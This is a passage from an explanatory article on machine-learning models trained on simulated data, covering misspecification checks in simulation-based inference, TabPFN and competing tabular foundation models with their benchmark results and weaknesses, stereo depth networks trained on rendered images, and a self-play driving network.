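They tried this on the early course of an epidemic among 100 people. They generated 1,000 datasets from a model in which infected people recover and become immune, then tested five models, each with a density network trained on 2,000 simulations. At the 5% threshold, the test rejected the correct model in 3.6% of cases. It rejected two plainly wrong models less than half the time. The rate was 41.9% for a model in which people never stop being infectious and 42.0% for one in which the risk of infection does not depend on how many people are infected. The test hardly ever rejected a model in which immunity can wear off, probably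 because such a model gives almost the same results when immunity lasts long enough.

These checks also cannot detect a wrong simulator when the observation looks ordinary. Suppose a gust carries a ball to 15 metres when it would otherwise have landed at 13. Many simulated throws reach 15 metres, so the observation passes the check and the network does not have to extrapolate. The network returns the correct posterior for throws without gusts, but that posterior may give the true angle very little probability.

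Some newer methods try to make the inference itself more robust. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and Warne, 2026) gives more weight in training to simulations near the real observation and combines this with a version of NPE designed for misspecified simulators. An earlier method by Ward and co-workers adds an explicit model of the difference between simulated and real summaries. Chatha and colleagues object that this requires assuming what form the simulator's errors take, which is hard to justify except for a few hand-picked summaries.

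## The record of deployed systems trained on simulated data

Networks closely related to those used in simulation-based inference fill in missing values in ordinary tables, and many people already use them on real data. The best known is TabPFN, from Prior Labs. The company's own paper, *TabPFN-3* (2026), reports more than three million downloads and over 200 published applications.

Deployed systems show that a network trained on simulated data can work on some real problems. They do not show why, because each combines a simulator, a network design and many adjustments that nobody varied one at a time. The success rate is also unknown, since people seldom publish failures. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists 100 published uses, including 51 in health care and the life sciences but only three in finance and insurance. Prior Labs reports strong interest from financial firms and attributes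 the low number to their reluctance to publish.

### How TabPFN trains on invented tables

TabPFN predicts one column of a table from the others, for example whether a patient has a disease from age and blood tests. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained its second version entirely on invented tables. Their program makes each table as follows:

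1. It draws the number of rows and columns and a level of difficulty.
2. It draws a random causal graph, in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others.
3. For each row, it feeds random noise into the graph's starting points and passes the values along the arrows. Each arrow applies a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise.
4. It picks some points in the graph as columns and one as the target.
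5. It distorts some columns, rounds others and deletes some cells.

The program then hides the target in some of the rows, and a transformer predicts it from the rest of the table.

Training took two million steps with 64 tables each, or about 130 million tables, and the network processed each table only once. It could not have memorised them. Each table had 128 hidden targets, so the targets across all the tables carried about 16 billion bits, even at one bit per target. The classification network had seven million parameters and could store about 25 million bits, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

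The program also draws a new causal graph for every table, so TabPFN has no fixed set of tasks to memorise, unlike the networks in the in-context regression experiments.

### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

Let D be the labelled rows of a table, x the known values in another row and y its hidden target. The network outputs a distribution q over possible targets, and training minimises

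L = −E[log q(y|x, D)]

where the average runs over tables from the program. The loss is almost the same as in neural posterior estimation, except that the network predicts a target instead of the simulator's settings. As Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, it is lowest when q is the exact Bayesian prediction for someone whose prior is the table-making program.

Consider a simple prior in which half of all invented tables have a target that always equals the first column, which contains only zeros and ones, and the other half have a target decided by a coin flip. In a new table, the target matches the first column in all three labelled rows. A table whose target follows the column always produces this pattern, and a coin-flip table produces it one time in eight, so the probability that the target follows the column is 8/9. The probability that the next target matches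 is then 8/9 + 1/9 · 1/2, or about 94%. The next target matches in about 94% of the training tables that begin this way, so the network minimizes its loss by outputting that figure, without explicitly doing the calculation.

For random causal graphs, the exact calculation is infeasible because it would have to weigh every possible graph and function, but the network needs only samples. As with any simulator, the argument applies only to the kind of data the program generates. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a rival set of models, states that such a network works well "to the extent that this table resembles those drawn from the prior".

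### From invented tables to real ones

A TabPFN user gives the network the labelled rows of a real table and the rows to predict as a single input. The network returns its predictions without changing any weights. Hollmann and colleagues expect it to overfit the labelled rows less than conventional methods do, because it fits no parameters to them.

On 29 real classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows each, TabPFN averaged 0.939 on a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0. CatBoost, a standard method that builds many small decision trees one after another, averaged 0.752, or 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average. CatBoost still scored higher on some of the datasets.

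TabPFN's advantage can be small on a particular problem. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction* (Ledingham, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,550 records of storms over burned land in the western United States to compare how well 15 models predicted which storms would set off a debris flow, a fast slide of mud and rock. The threat score is the number of correctly predicted debris flows divided by the sum of that number, the missed debris flows and the false alarms. TabPFN had the highest score, 0.637, but the best tree-based models were close behind.

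Those records come from only 34 fires. Ledingham and colleagues split the records at random, so some from the same fire could appear in both the training and test sets. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well any of the models would do after a new fire.

### Current results on TabArena

Neuralk-AI trained its models Seldon (about 213 million parameters) and Seldon-Mini (27 million) on synthetic tables only. Its report gives their rankings on TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 real datasets, as of 16 November 2026. Seldon came fourth and Seldon-Mini seventh among 109 entries. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, with an untuned random forest (an older tree-based method) fixed at 1000. Seldon scored 1904, so by the Elo formula it would beat the untuned random forest in more than 99% of comparisons.

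LimiX-2, at 1998, and Kumo-Tabular, at 1971, scored above them. These gaps are within the uncertainty, because Seldon's 95% interval overlaps those of all three entries ahead of it. A third Neuralk-AI model, Seldon+, scored 1947 on the classification datasets in the company's own run. Neuralk-AI does not disclose the model's design or training, so that score is not evidence about synthetic data.

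The ranking changes quickly. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that a version of the model ranked first among 89 methods. Two months later, Seldon won more than half of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5. The approach also extends to linked tables, where a system built on TabPFN-3.5 outperformed one that uses PLUREL's synthetic databases.

Overfitting has not stopped performance from improving as these networks have grown. TabPFN's results improved as it went from about 7 million parameters in the version 2 classifier to 220 million in TabPFN-3.5. Prior Labs also changed the architecture and the program that generates its training tables, so the improvement cannot be credited to size alone.

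### The dispute over benchmark overfitting

In 2022, Bojan Tunguz objected that the datasets used to test TabPFN's first version were extremely small and "very easy to overfit". Others doubted that one large network could work well on every table.

A network that has never trained on a benchmark can still overfit to it through its designers' choices. Hollmann and colleagues chose the settings of their synthetic-table generator by training networks under different settings and scoring them on real tables. For TabPFN-2.5, Prior Labs trained about 100 networks, scored them on a private set of tables, and used the previous TabPFN to predict the scores of 10,000 further combinations of settings.

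Müller and colleagues write that synthetic training leaves "no possibility" of data leakage. That is true of the training examples, but the settings carry some information from real tables. Hollmann and colleagues kept these tables separate from their test datasets, which rules out direct copying. If both sets contain similar kinds of data, benchmark scores could still be somewhat better than results on unfamiliar tables.

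McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, tested TabPFN on tasks unlike the usual benchmarks. One was to classify 57 tissue samples as normal, biopsy or cancer from 22,283 gene measurements, although the first version of TabPFN was meant for at most 100 columns. TabPFN clearly beat two of the three standard methods and almost matched the third, logistic regression. The methods ranked in the same order when McCarter trained on four laboratory batches and tested on the fifth.

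On small images converted to rows of numbers, the first version did well with few training images but fell behind other methods with 300 or 1,000. The second version rose to a middle rank among the methods on handwritten digits.

The first version behaved oddly on very simple inputs. McCarter gave it one red point at −1 and one green point at +1, then added copies of the red point. Red became more likely on the left, as expected, but green unexpectedly became more likely on the right. The network also did not pick up repeating patterns, and its predictions drifted towards 50% as he added more cycles. The second version gave bumpier predictions on such inputs.

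That version did surprisingly well on parity, which is hard for networks to learn by gradient descent. Given the labels of 127 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, it predicted the remaining labels with over 99% accuracy.

McCarter found no evidence that TabPFN's results came solely from overfitting to public benchmarks. His conclusion is based on a handful of tests, one with only 57 samples, and doesn't rule out some overfitting. Results on private data make overfitting less plausible as the sole explanation. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-2.5 on over 100 private business and medical problems, and it beat tree-based methods after an hour of tuning. However, the company chose those problems itself.

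### Where tabular models still fail

Neuralk-AI made synthetic tabular tests with a known best possible accuracy. Each test has an easy version and harder versions that add a single difficulty. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost between the easy version and the hardest, as a percentage adjusted for the best possible accuracy. Seldon is the same size as Kumo-Tabular, and Seldon-Mini is the same size as Kumo-Tabular-Small.

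| Difficulty | Seldon | Kumo-Tabular | Seldon-Mini | Kumo-Tabular-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 8 bits | 0.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 46.5 |
| Rapidly alternating target | 2.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 500 irrelevant columns | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| A column with 1,000 categories | 8.3 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 200 classes to predict | 14.1 | 11.7 | 15.0 | 14.5 |

Seldon-Mini solved the parity problem, but Kumo-Tabular, which is about eight times larger, did not. The two families have similar architectures, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them, including their choice of synthetic tables. Neuralk-AI designed the tests and may have chosen problems that its own models handle well.

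Every model that Neuralk-AI scored lost at least 11% with 200 classes. Seldon's table-making program never produces tables with more than ten classes, so the model has to split a 200-class problem into many ten-way choices and combine the answers. More tables from the same program would not train the model on 200 classes.

Real tables also cause trouble when the rows to predict differ from the labelled ones, for instance because they come from a later year or another hospital. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, includes many such cases. According to Prior Labs, even the best tabular models did worse on these cases than carefully tuned conventional methods.

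For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the program that generates its simulated tables so that in some of them the test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The model ranks first overall on BeyondArena. On datasets with up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best conventional methods when the test rows come from new groups or later dates, but across all dataset sizes, tuned neural networks still lead in both cases. Prior Labs also improved the network at the same time and did not measure how much the new tables contributed.

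### Adding real tables

Prior Labs trained the basic TabPFN-2.5 only on synthetic tables. It also released Real-TabPFN-2.5, which was trained further on 43 real tables from the public collections OpenML and Kaggle. To avoid training on test data, the company compared the tables' names, column descriptions, and row and column contents with those in its own test sets and the TabArena benchmark, then checked the descriptions by hand.

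The two versions allow an unusually clean comparison, because they share an architecture and the same synthetic training. *TabICLv2* (2026) compares both on TALENT, a large benchmark on which a lower average rank is better:

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 4.66 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 5.11 |
| TabPFN-2.5, synthetic tables only | 5.45 |

The real tables improved the average rank by 0.34. An earlier experiment gave a similar result. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that further training on real tables made the second TabPFN better on most datasets, and that the gains were larger when the real training data included more and bigger datasets. The programs that generated simulated tables at that time evidently missed something that real tables contain.

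Even so, Prior Labs went back to training on synthetic tables alone for TabPFN-3, which outperformed every other model on TabArena when it appeared in May 2026. Real tables might still have helped, since TabPFN-3 also had a new architecture and about five times as many parameters as TabPFN-2.5, but the result shows that other improvements can outweigh the lack of real tables.

Real tables also have drawbacks. Neuralk-AI notes that the supply of different tables is limited and that developers must keep training tables separate from benchmarks. Hollmann and colleagues add concerns about privacy and copyright. Nobody has published a comparison of the newest networks trained with and without real tables, so it is unknown whether better table-making programs now let networks do as well without them.

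### Depth from rendered pictures

Two cameras side by side record an object at slightly different positions in their pictures. The size of this shift gives the distance:

distance = focal length · camera spacing / shift

If two cameras are 10 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that shifts by 20 pixels between their images is 5 metres away. At 20 metres the shift is only 5 pixels, and measuring it as 4 would put the object at 25 metres. Training a network to find these shifts therefore requires very accurate labels. A rendering program can calculate the shift for every pixel, whereas a laser scanner in a real scene provides measurements for only some pixels.

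For *FoundationStereo*, Wen, Trepte and colleagues (2025) rendered a million pairs of pictures with varied objects, lighting and camera positions. They removed pairs on which a trained network did very badly, because many of these were too ambiguous to learn from, and rendered replacements. This selection depends on a network's errors, so the remaining pictures no longer follow the renderer's original distribution. The finished network did very well on standard benchmarks of real photographs without any training on them.

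FoundationStereo's success is not due to simulation alone, because part of the network came from an earlier depth model trained on real photographs. Wen and colleagues included that part to narrow the gap between rendered and real images. They also name transparent objects as a weakness, since their dataset contains few of them. A faster successor, *Fast-FoundationStereo* (2025), adds 1.4 million automatically labelled real stereo pairs to the rendered training data.

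### Driving learned by self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) describes a driving network trained without human driving data. In the simulator, copies of the network control all the traffic, and each learns by trial and error to reach its destination without crashing. The vehicles and driving styles vary, so the network encounters many kinds of road user. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, and one computer with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving per hour.

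The network outperformed earlier methods on three driving benchmarks, including some that use recorded traffic from real roads. In the training simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

Neither result comes from a real car. The 17.5-year figure estimates performance on new samples from the simulator, so it leaves out the transfer gap. The recorded scenes provide some evidence about real traffic, but a recorded driver may not react when the simulated car does something different. The network also receives the positions of roads and vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to infer them from its sensors. The stereo network processed real camera images, but it did not have to act on its predictions.

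### What the working systems have in common

In all three cases, the simulation provides labels or rewards with almost no extra work. The program that generates a table also generates the hidden targets, a renderer computes the distance to every surface, and a driving simulator can detect every collision. The developers could therefore produce enormous amounts of data without human labelling errors.

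The deployed systems' training data also varied in the features that would be new in use, instead of consisting of endless versions of a few cases. TabPFN's program draws a new causal graph for each table, and the stereo and driving simulators vary scenes and road users. This is domain randomisation on a large scale. Failed projects may also have had varied data and labels that were easy to produce, so neither guarantees success.

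The real task must also fall within or close to the range of the simulations. Many of the known weaknesses are near the edge of that range, such as tables with 200 classes, rows from later years and glass objects. Developers found these by testing, as ATLAS did when it checked its taggers against other simulators and real collisions. A user with a labelled table can test TabPFN in seconds by hiding some of the labels and comparing its predictions with them, but an equivalent test of a driving network requires a real car and a great many kilometres of traffic.
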